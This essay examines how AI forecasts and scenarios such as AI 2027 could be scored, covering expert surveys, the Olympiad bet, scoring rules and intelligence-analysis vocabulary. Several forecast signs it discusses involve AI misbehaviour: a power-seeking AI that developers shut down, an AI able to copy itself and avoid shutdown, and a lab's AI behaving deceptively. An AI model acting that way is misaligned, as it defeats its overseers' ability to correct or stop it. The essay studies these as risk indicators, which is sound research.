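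If the issue were whether AI progress will accelerate itself, one driver would be how much AI research AI systems can do, and another would be the supply of computing power. Spending on data centres would be a natural signal for the latter. This keeps every question relevant to the issue, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers will separate the scenarios, since data-centre spending would also rise in many stories without a takeoff. Somebody still has to write down how likely each signal is under each scenario, much as intelligence analysts rate evidence against several competing hypotheses. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

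| Sign by the end of 2029 | Takeoff | Gradual disempowerment | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia announces a faster AI chip | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| The biggest AI companies' combined revenue is at least double its 2026 level | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| An outside evaluator finds that AI has made a company's AI progress at least five times as fast | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| Labour's share of US GDP falls by at least three percentage points | 30% | 60% | 10% |

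A reader who starts by giving takeoff, gradual disempowerment and a plateau a one-third chance each would lower the plateau to about 13% after seeing revenue double, but would still be unable to choose between the other two. If labour's share then falls and nobody reports a fivefold speed-up, gradual disempowerment rises to 78%, while takeoff falls to 18% and the plateau to 4%. The chip has almost no effect on these probabilities.

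This calculation assumes that the signs are independent within each story. If AI companies' profits are large enough to push down labour's share by themselves, the revenue sign and the labour sign partly measure the same thing, and the reader should end up less confident than 78%.

### Asking people what would change their minds

The Institute's *Conditional Trees* study, which produced the "administrative disempowerment" question, searched systematically for informative signs. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then suggested events that would raise that probability a lot if they happened by some date, such as 2030. The events had to be at least 10% likely, which ruled out the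 seizure of parliament. Each interviewee picked the best event, said how far it would raise their estimate, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a branching diagram of how each event changes the probability of what follows.

Question writers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. They tried to preserve what the interviewee meant, but adjusted thresholds when the answer would otherwise have been too predictable.

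Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, giving the probability of the sign and the probability of extinction if it appeared. Those two numbers and a person's starting estimate of extinction determine what their estimate should be if the sign doesn't appear. The researchers used these and other ratings to choose a shortlist. The same eight people spent around 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 worried experts answered three or six questions each. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

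The table shows what share of their uncertainty each group expected some of the signs to remove, on the entropy measure.

| Sign | Year | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
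| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Investment in AI is high and safety indicators are poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
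| AI passes a well-known Turing test bet (from a forecasting platform) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year by itself | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The superforecasters tended to prefer signs of actual harm, while the experts cared more about alignment. Sometimes the same sign would move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. If no AI were both capable and aligned by 2070, the experts' estimates would rise by half on average, but the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this to mean that there probably wasn't any highly capable AI. Asking about capability and alignment separately would have avoided this ambiguity.

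Warning shots are similarly ambiguous. In a discussion with McCaslin and colleagues, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why experts thought a warning shot would make extinction more likely, when it might frighten governments into acting. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that the sample was tiny and that people might find it hard to recover from this particular kind of warning shot. In the Institute's other study, a question about escalating disasters made the worried group less worried, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. So the same general sign can raise or lower people's concern, depending on whether they expect anyone to respond.

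The ranking is fragile. The high score for administrative disempowerment came mostly from one superforecaster, who gave that sign only a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For that person, the sign was 25% as informative as an oracle. Without them, the group's average falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, which is below four of the other six interview questions due by 2030. The choice of measure also matters, since the same person's answers score only 5% on the variance measure. McCaslin and colleagues kept the outlier because one person out of eight may represent a real faction, and the experts also ranked the question first among those due by 2030. But none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant in either group.

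The researchers compared the 13 interview questions they tested with ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a difference that would arise by chance only about one time in 40. Among later questions, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Two of the platform questions, about AI-made films and language models playing chess, scored 0.00%.

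Without the outlier, the advantage would still be roughly six to one. A bigger problem is that most of the interview questions had passed a filter based partly on quick ratings from the same eight superforecasters, while the platform questions were selected for popularity. People on Metaculus choose questions because they find them interesting, so popularity is a poor guide to diagnostic value. A fairer test would let the superforecasters pick their favourites from both sets and have different people rate them.

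The filter probably also discarded good questions. Five people who knew the worried experts well had stood in for them at that stage, and their choices for 2030 matched the experts' poorly. The question about AI buying goods, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the ratings, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

### Worried and unworried people look for a deciding question

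In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, debating and forecasting. The median time spent was 31 hours for the worried group and 80 for the sceptics. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers might change the participants' minds. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for longer study.

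One of the best questions that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, so a yes would worry them. If several more years of progress passed without these abilities appearing, the worried group would be reassured. The typical pair, one person from each group, started 22.7 percentage points apart on the risk of existential catastrophe and expected the answer to narrow the gap to 21.48 points, a reduction of about 1.2 points, or 5%.

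One explanation is that the two groups expect similar things to happen by 2030. If so, we should expect a small number. Suppose a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic who puts it at 1% both give a sign a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, they will move to 45% and 3%, and if it doesn't, to 20% and 0.5%. The gap between them will then be either 42 or 19.5 points, and the average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the 24 points they started with. When two people agree on how likely a sign is, checking for it won't bring them closer together on average, however much it changes each person's estimate.

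Now suppose that the worried person gives the sign a 60% chance and the sceptic gives it 10%. If the sign appears, they will move to 35% and 5.5%. If it doesn't, they will move to 10% and 0.5%. If the real chance of the sign is, say, 30%, the expected gap between them falls from 24 points to 15.5. To close a gap, people need a question that they both care about and expect different answers to.

The groups in the *Conditional Trees* study, which overlapped heavily with these, disagreed somewhat about the near future. The experts gave the study's 2030 signs an average chance of 42%, while the superforecasters gave them 30%. For a costly incident in which a leading lab's AI behaves deceptively, the experts' estimate was 66% and the superforecasters' was 32%. These estimates differ by about a factor of two or less, but the groups' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of 67. Most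 of that disagreement must come from what they expect later or how they interpret the same events.

The other explanation is that the questions were poor. Ten minutes is a short time to think about a difficult forecast, and a crucial question might have been among the 200 or so ideas that nobody developed. Still, better wording probably wouldn't have been enough. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about every combination of four of their best signs: the million deaths, administrative disempowerment, cheap pathogens and a power-seeking AI. If all four appeared, their average estimate of the probability of extinction would rise roughly tenfold, from 0.94% to about 10%, but it would still be lower than the experts' estimate before any of the signs had appeared.

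There is some reason to distrust these predicted updates, though, because people can change their minds substantially without any of the listed signs appearing. The superforecasters' average had been only 0.25% in July 2023. By the following spring, two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, perhaps because of the news or because the exercise made them think. In the adversarial collaboration, too, three of the six worried participants who became less worried attributed this to politicians and the public taking AI more seriously.

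Rosenberg and colleagues mostly favour the view that the two groups disagree about the long term and about more basic assumptions. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group starts from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Each group also thought that knowing whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030 would be highly informative. This is reasonable but doesn't help much, because the peers would need some other sign to go on.

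The two groups' agreement about the near term seems to explain more of the result than bad questions do. The search was too short to rule out a better question. Anyone looking for one should choose events that the two groups expect to turn out differently, rather than the most frightening event they can both imagine.

### The Olympiad disagreement

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky found an event of this kind when they disagreed about whether, by 2025, an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, thinks the future is much harder to predict than Christiano does. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance to an AI winning gold and a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, which Christiano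 later treated as exactly 16%.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that AI systems from both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that the bet had resolved yes.

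The likelihood ratio is $0.16/0.08 = 2$ in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky 67%, and one who had given him 20% should raise that to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been $0.92/0.84$, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the first reader would have given Christiano 52%.

Even this factor of two is probably too high, because the two men may not have been predicting the same event. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, several months later. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before the result, Christiano said he would have given about 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Yudkowsky's 16% is 1.6 times that,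 so a reader who started with equal confidence in the two views should now put 62% on Yudkowsky's.

How much to update also depends on what the reader is updating about. The ratio compares two numbers that each came from a few hours' thought at most. Christiano called the bet a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little bearing on whether AI progress is continuous. One commenter expected most people in deep learning to give a figure above 16%, and presumably many of them reject Yudkowsky's views on takeoff. Christiano originally wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. When another commenter suggested multiplying it by something like 1.05 instead, he agreed that doubling was unreasonable as a general recommendation. A reader interested in takeoff rather than mathematics contests should probably stay close to 1.05.

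Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of about 2.3 and 2. But with only an 8% chance of a gold, he could expect the bet to remove 1.3% of his uncertainty about a hard takeoff, by the Institute's measure. That is about what the superforecasters expected from the question on pathogens.

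Christiano wanted more bets because one like this provides little evidence. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, the bet would gain him on average only 0.05 of a factor of two (on a logarithmic scale), so he would need about 20 independent bets to gain a whole factor of two. But the two men had trouble finding even one. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time.

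AI's 2025 Olympiad gold also came earlier than both groups in the Institute's 2022 tournament had expected. The superforecasters' median date for the first gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, so the more worried group was closer. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from these medians, because they don't show what probability either group gave to a gold in 2025. The result might not have changed many minds about the risk anyway, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group.

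## Can a whole scenario be given a single score?

The Olympiad bet settled one claim, but *AI 2027* makes at least 53, and anyone who grades them all will want to combine the results. The strictest test is whether every claim came true, which almost no scenario could pass. If ten independent claims each have an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Even an author who judged those odds perfectly should expect two of the ten to fail.

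The claims in a good story support each other, which raises the chance that they all come true. If the first has an 80% chance, and each of the other nine has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have come true, the whole story has a chance of $0.8 \times 0.95^9$, or about 50%. But a story can't be more probable than its least likely detail. Lifland told AXRP that the particular goals the AIs develop in *AI 2027* had a probability of maybe 10% or 20%, so the full story can't be more probable than that.

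### Why detail makes a story convincing

Readers don't usually apply this discount. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe a test on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, even though the invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

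Tversky and Kahneman think that people naturally judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher probability raises their estimate that both will happen. In another of their experiments, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. Only 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. When the statement added that his motive was to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did.

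A kinder possible explanation is that the forecasters in Istanbul who were asked only about a suspension never thought of an invasion of Poland. They could not have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because, as *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each forecaster saw only one version of the question. If so, their mistake was failing to imagine one path to the outcome, and a scenario that describes such a path helps its readers. Those readers should then raise their estimate of the outcome by any path until it is at least as high as their estimate for the path they have just read about.

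The error isn't universal either. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) notes that most conjunctions don't produce it, and attributes the pattern to random noise in people's judgements. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that such errors can disappear when people think about frequencies, such as how many cases out of 100 (Collins' *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* covers their dispute). AI scenarios are probably prone to the error, since they consist mostly of causes and effects and there are no past takeoffs to count.

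Critics can make the opposite mistake of underrating an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios lead people to do this. Showing that *AI 2027* is improbable in its details therefore does little to show that an AI catastrophe is improbable.

### One small scenario, scored five ways

Since every detailed story will be wrong somewhere, a grader needs a way to give partial credit. In an example with invented numbers, two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, each give probabilities for six claims in early 2027. Each also writes a story containing the answers they think more likely. A simple extrapolation of past trends provides a baseline.

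| Claim, due by the end of 2028 | Trend | Ruth | Omar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biggest AI companies' combined revenue doubles | 90% | 90% | 90% | True |
| A leading AI company halves its research staff | 10% | 20% | 70% | True |
| A second leading AI company does the same | 10% | 20% | 70% | True |
| Congress passes a tax on AI agents | 10% | 10% | 60% | False |
| The US government takes over an AI company | 10% | 10% | 60% | False |
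| US unemployment passes 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% | False |

In Ruth's story, revenue doubles and nothing else on the list happens, so she gets four of six answers right. In Omar's story, everything on the list happens, and he gets three right, so Ruth has the higher hit rate.

A hit rate needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on which claims the grader counts. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* marks 14 of its 53 claims as confirmed, which is 26%. Including the claims it marks as ahead or on track raises the count to 27, or 51%. Leaving out claims that are only "emerging" or not yet testable raises the rate to 27 out of 31, or 87%.

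Ruth's 67% also looks less impressive beside the baseline, because someone who wrote a story by following the trend would have given the same six answers and got the same score. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) makes this point about its own record of 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, which is a hit rate of 53%, or 59% with half credit for the partial hits. A coin flip is the wrong comparison for that record because most of the predictions are of unusual events. Somebody who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without telling anyone much.

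To give credit for surprising claims, a grader can subtract the number of hits expected from the trend. For Ruth's story that is $6 \times 0.9 = 5.4$, so her four hits give her a score of −1.4. For Omar's it is $0.9 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.4$, so his three hits give him +1.6. If the trend's probabilities are right, he can't expect to gain by adding wild claims, because each one raises his expected hits by as much as it raises his actual hits on average. However, this method ignores how confident he was, and each of his three false alarms lowers his score by only 0.1.

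Log scores do account for confidence. Adding them up one claim at a time puts Omar very slightly ahead, with −3.57 to Ruth's −3.64, but it treats the two staff cuts as unrelated. Ruth gave the second cut an 80% chance if the first happened, because she thought a rival would probably copy a company that halved its research staff. Omar thought the first cut would make no difference to the second.

The chain rule of probability allows for this by scoring each claim given the results of those before it:

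$$\ln P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \ln P(x_1) + \ln P(x_2 \mid x_1) + \dots + \ln P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}).$$

Ruth's 20% for the second cut becomes 80%, which raises her total to −2.25, while Omar's stays at −3.57.

| Method | Ruth | Omar | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 67% | 50% | Ruth |
| Hit rate minus the trend's hit rate | 0 points | −17 points | Ruth |
| Hits minus expected hits | −1.4 | +1.6 | Omar |
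| Log score, each claim separately | −3.64 | −3.57 | Omar |
| Log score, chain rule | −2.25 | −3.57 | Ruth |

The chain rule is the best of these when the forecasters have supplied the conditional probabilities it needs. Its total is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the exact combination of results, so the order of the claims doesn't matter and no event is counted twice. The gap between Ruth's and Omar's totals means that Ruth gave that combination about 3.7 times the probability that Omar did.

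To cover every combination of results, a forecaster needs 63 probabilities for six claims and about nine quadrillion for 53. Asking for each probability after the earlier claims have resolved would be much easier, but by then the forecaster has read the news, so the score no longer applies to the original scenario. A reasonable compromise is to ask for conditional probabilities only within small groups of obviously related claims.

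Even then, the right score depends on how it will be used. A reader deciding whose probabilities to trust should prefer Ruth. A company that wanted early warning of staff cuts might have found Omar's forecasts more useful, as long as it could tolerate three false alarms.

### Fifty-three claims may amount to three tests

Related claims also affect how much a score can prove. If the results of $n$ claims have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

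$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With 53 claims and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent claims is $53/16.6$, or about 3. The 0.3 is a guess, but not an extreme one, because nearly all the claims depend on how fast AI improves. If a scenario gets about half its claims right, the standard error of its hit rate is about 28 percentage points with this correlation, compared with about 7 if the claims were independent. A hit rate of 51% is therefore compatible with a very good method or a rather bad one.

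Adding more claims of the same sort hardly helps. Ten of them count as about 2.7 independent claims, and an infinite number would count as only 3.3. Looking for claims that depend on different things is better, since 53 claims with a correlation of 0.05 would count as nearly 15 independent ones.

*AI 2027* seems to contain more than one kind of prediction. The tracker's author finds that most of the scenario's predictions about AI capabilities are running late, whereas several about security and government have come true early. An overall hit rate hides this difference, so a grader should at least score the groups separately. For predictions that tend to run early or late together, it may make more sense to estimate a single pace multiplier (the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story) than to count dozens of hits.

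### When the author gave no probabilities

Most of these methods require probabilities, which scenarios rarely include. The obvious solution is to ask the author for them, preferably before the outcomes are known. Lifland, who had no particular reason to misremember his probability, gave it as "maybe 10% or 20%" and said he had forgotten the exact figure. An author whose claim has just failed also has a motive to misremember.

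A grader can also try to infer the probabilities, either from words such as "likely" or from the story itself. Inferring them from the story is risky because its dates may partly reflect how much work it would take to change them. According to Lifland, moving *AI 2027* to 2028 or 2029 would have required a great deal of rewriting.

Other people's probabilities are easier to find. On Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, traders at one point gave a 70% chance that the leading company would have revenue of $45 billion, 65% that the mainstream view of AI would change, 48% that AIs would be able to do everything a computer science degree teaches, 28% that a public model would be trained with a certain amount of computing power, and 9% that China would nationalise AI research. These add up to 2.2 expected hits out of five. If four came true, the scenario would have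 1.8 more hits than the traders' probabilities implied. This comparison doesn't measure the authors' confidence, and it may give them too little credit, since the traders had read the scenario and could see some of the news.

The last option is to compare the scenario with a rival and count only the claims on which they disagree. If they disagree on eight claims and one scenario is right about seven, it would do at least that well by luck alone about 3.5% of the time, assuming the claims are independent. This method doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a sceptic who has written a scenario.

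### The case against scoring scenarios

Many professional scenario writers would say that scoring scenarios misses the point, because scenarios exist to widen people's thinking. The classic account is *Scenarios* (1985) by Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s. Wack considered forecasts dangerous because they are right fairly often. They usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when something big changes, which is when managers need them most.

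Wack's team first tried to write scenarios that wouldn't embarrass them when later compared with events. They dropped this aim and tried instead to change how Shell's managers pictured the world, by separating what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone who knows the river can say that cities downstream will flood within days. The team thought an oil shortage was also bound to happen, because the main producing countries either had limited reserves or couldn't usefully spend the money from pumping more.

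Some of the resulting scenarios would make no sense as predictions. In one, which Wack called the "three-miracles" scenario, oil supply kept up with demand. That required huge discoveries, oil-producing countries that were happy to use up their reserves, and no wars, accidents or surges in demand. The first miracle alone required every oil region to provide the reserves needed from it, and Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30% chance of doing so. If there were five regions and their chances were independent, the chance that all of them would succeed would be about 0.2%. Managers had thought of business as usual as the safe assumption, and the scenario showed them how much had to go right for it to continue.

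Two other "phantom" scenarios delayed the crisis by 5 and 15 years. The team thought both were illusions, but used them to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early. A grader who marked them wrong would misunderstand their purpose.

Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, adds in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that only stories can capture people's hopes, fears and beliefs about the future. The writer Stewart Brand praised the book, saying scenarios ensure "you are almost never wrong about the future". That may appeal to a planner, but it should worry a grader, because no one can learn what to expect from a set of stories that covers everything.

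In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply similar thinking to AI. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise around a particular date. They think governments should prepare for the early arrival of very capable AI as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is. They also want governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects by themselves or automating more than half of AI research.

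This is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. A government can't prepare for every plausible scenario, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that talk of catastrophic risks could justify almost any amount of precaution. To know when to stop preparing, somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely. Sarma and colleagues' triggers also have thresholds already, so they need only dates and sources to become scorable claims.

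Wack's own success story was also a forecast. By 1973 his team was certain that a major disruption in oil supply would come and unsure only of when. Their 1972 scenarios had put it in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. A fair grader would credit them for the event and deduct something for the date. The 1972 scenarios did much worse on Wack's preferred measure, since no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them in the months that followed. Both scores are useful, and a scenario can do well on one and badly on the other.

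### Readers treat scenarios as forecasts anyway

Readers of scenarios want to know what will happen, even when planners don't intend to predict it. Wilkinson and Kupers report in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that when Shell presented three scenarios, managers were tempted to choose the middle one as a best guess. From 1989, Shell normally used two. Techdirt's *The Man Who Saw The Future* (2003) mentions another company that studied its positive scenarios and ignored the negative one.

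Some readers treated "The Long Boom" as a prediction even though it was labelled a scenario. Schwartz and Peter Leyden published the story in 1997 in the magazine *Wired*, whose cover promised 25 years of prosperity. A sidebar, quoted in *Revisiting the Long Boom*, described it as "a scenario, one possible future" and listed ten things that could spoil it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom*, a review of the later book, still presented the scenario as a prediction of 20 years of growth. Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, asked on the 25th anniversary how the magazine's prophecies had fared.

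Other readers came to see the list of spoilers as prophetic. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf says that basically all ten happened, including a kleptocracy in Russia and an uncontrollable plague. So the same article can count as a failure or a success, depending on which part people read. If Schwartz and Leyden had said how likely they thought the boom and each spoiler were, readers could at least have settled which it was.

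An article in The Good Men Project argues that *AI 2027* became a forecast because its authors published the scenario without alternatives. It does have two endings, partly because the authors worried that a single one would make them look too confident. Lifland says that readers still focused on the year 2027 more than the team had expected, partly because of the title.

It seems fairest to let authors exempt parts of a scenario from scoring, but only in advance. Lifland says the *AI 2027* team tried to depict what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and the government's role, and then filled in details they knew were improbable. A grader should therefore put most weight on the big questions. If an author calls a claim an illustration only after it has failed, the claim should count as a miss.

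### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

Some authors hope their scenarios won't come true. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading company's AI model in early 2027. If companies read this, improve their security and stop the theft, a simple hit rate will count the prediction as a miss even though it was useful.

A forecaster can guard against this by giving separate probabilities. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of a theft at 40% if companies leave their security as it is and 10% if they improve it, while a sceptic says 5% either way. The companies improve it and no theft happens. The likelihood ratio is $0.90/0.95$, or about 0.95, so the result is almost no evidence against the worried forecaster. A grader who used the 40% instead would get $0.60/0.95$, or about 0.63, and unfairly mark the worried forecaster down.

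Without such probabilities, anyone whose prediction failed could claim to have prevented the predicted event. That claim is somewhat credible if the precautions clearly came first, and more so if investigators find an attempted theft that the old security wouldn't have stopped, or if a company that took no precautions was robbed. Successful warnings may be fairly rare in any case. Shell told the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about the coming crisis, and Wack's team concluded from these talks that the governments would react only after it had happened.

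Predictions can also help bring about what they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate. Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling, because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. A story about an AI race between the US and China could similarly encourage one. If so, the prediction would still count as correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the authors had understood what governments would have done without the story.

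### What would count as a miss?

The probabilities in the theft example are conditional forecasts, which say how likely something is if some condition holds. A grader scores them if the condition is met and annuls them if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because a plain 20% chance of some event doesn't tell a government whether its own actions would change that figure. (A conditional forecast may not tell it either. If governments restrict AI only when it has become frightening, disasters could be more common after restrictions even if the restrictions help.)

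In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as technically feasible. Before then, its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. One of them, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance that AI would reach the project's Automated Coder milestone by January 2030.

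If that date passes without an Automated Coder, it is unclear whether the forecast was more wrong than right or does not count. Taken literally, the condition that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible is never met. Some company could always have bought more chips, and there will always be a lawsuit or a delayed power station to blame, so the condition could excuse every failure.

If a forecast is conditional on there being no slowdown, graders will also annul failures more readily than successes. If the Automated Coder arrives on time despite some new regulation, people will naturally count the forecast as a success, since the AI would presumably have arrived at least as early without the regulation. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of 100 separate predictions, and only 40 come true. If graders annul half of the 60 failures because of slowdowns and none of the successes,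 40 of the remaining 70, or 57%, will have come true, and the overconfident forecaster will look almost perfectly calibrated. To avoid this, graders have to decide whether the condition held without considering whether the milestone was reached, and annul successes as well as failures when it didn't hold.

The AI Futures Project could make this easier by listing what counts as a slowdown, such as a law that limits the computing power used for training, or a pause of at least three months at the leading company. Ordinary lawsuits and chip shortages wouldn't count. The project could also ask graders to extend the deadline by the length of a short pause instead of annulling the forecast.

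Forecasts of intermediate steps can be tested sooner. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain over working without AI was doubling every five months. At that rate, they would be working about six times as fast as without AI by August 2027. If nothing on the list has happened by then and the best available measurements show only a threefold speedup, the forecast should count as a miss.

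## What has intelligence analysis learned from scoring its own judgements?

Kokotajlo's estimate can turn out to be wrong because it contains a number. Intelligence agencies have mostly expressed their judgements in words. Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that produced the US government's main intelligence estimates, learned in 1951 how little those words could convey. That March, the board concluded in one estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Kent what odds the board had in mind.

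In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that he personally put the odds at around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. The other board members had all agreed to the wording, but when Kent asked what odds they had in mind, their figures ranged from about 20% to 80%.

No attack came, so the sentence would get a Brier score of 0.04 if it meant the 20% chance that the least worried member had in mind, and 0.64 if it meant the most worried member's 80%. This was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had really agreed about the others.

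### Fixing what the words mean

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to tie each phrase to a range of probabilities. They began with 11 phrases, but these implied finer distinctions than the evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and kept only five. They also decided that nobody should modify the word "possible", which ruled out "serious possibility".

Some colleagues resisted Kent's attempt to establish an agreed vocabulary. He called them "poets" because they thought writing about uncertain matters could convey only a general sense. One of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent gave up the attempt.

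The US government adopted an official scale much later. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to require checks on how agencies express uncertainty. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is the current version. (ODNI is the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

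| Directive 203 | Range | Kent's nearest term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

The Directive's scale suits questions about coups and elections better than questions about human extinction. For example, the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* gave extinction from AI a 0.25% chance, which is too low for any of the scale's terms.

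The Directive also separates the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the evidence behind it. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The Directive doesn't let analysts combine likelihood and confidence in one sentence.

A scale helps only if readers know it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They measured how far each answer overlapped with the Directive's range. For example, if someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range and the official 5–20% share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

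With no guidance, the average overlap was 32%. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised it to 66%. Putting the scale behind a link, or in a box that appeared when readers hovered over the phrase, made no substantial difference. In a pilot, only four of 12 people noticed the box.

Perhaps the verbal phrase isn't needed. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with NATO's scale on 1,202 people and found that readers understood numbers better than words. They found no further advantage in printing both.

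### Scoring prose after the fact

Graders can't go back and make analysts use numbers, but they can estimate what a report implied. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, tried this on 14 documents, mostly about the Middle East and Africa. Two were US National Intelligence Estimates, and the others came from the private firms Stratfor and Jane's. The method has four steps:

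1. Someone extracts every forecast from the document and keeps close to its wording, however vague.
2. Several readers each write down the probability that the document implies for each event, whatever they believe themselves. The researchers average these.
3. Other people, who haven't seen the document, judge whether each event happened.
4. The researchers score the averages like ordinary forecasts.

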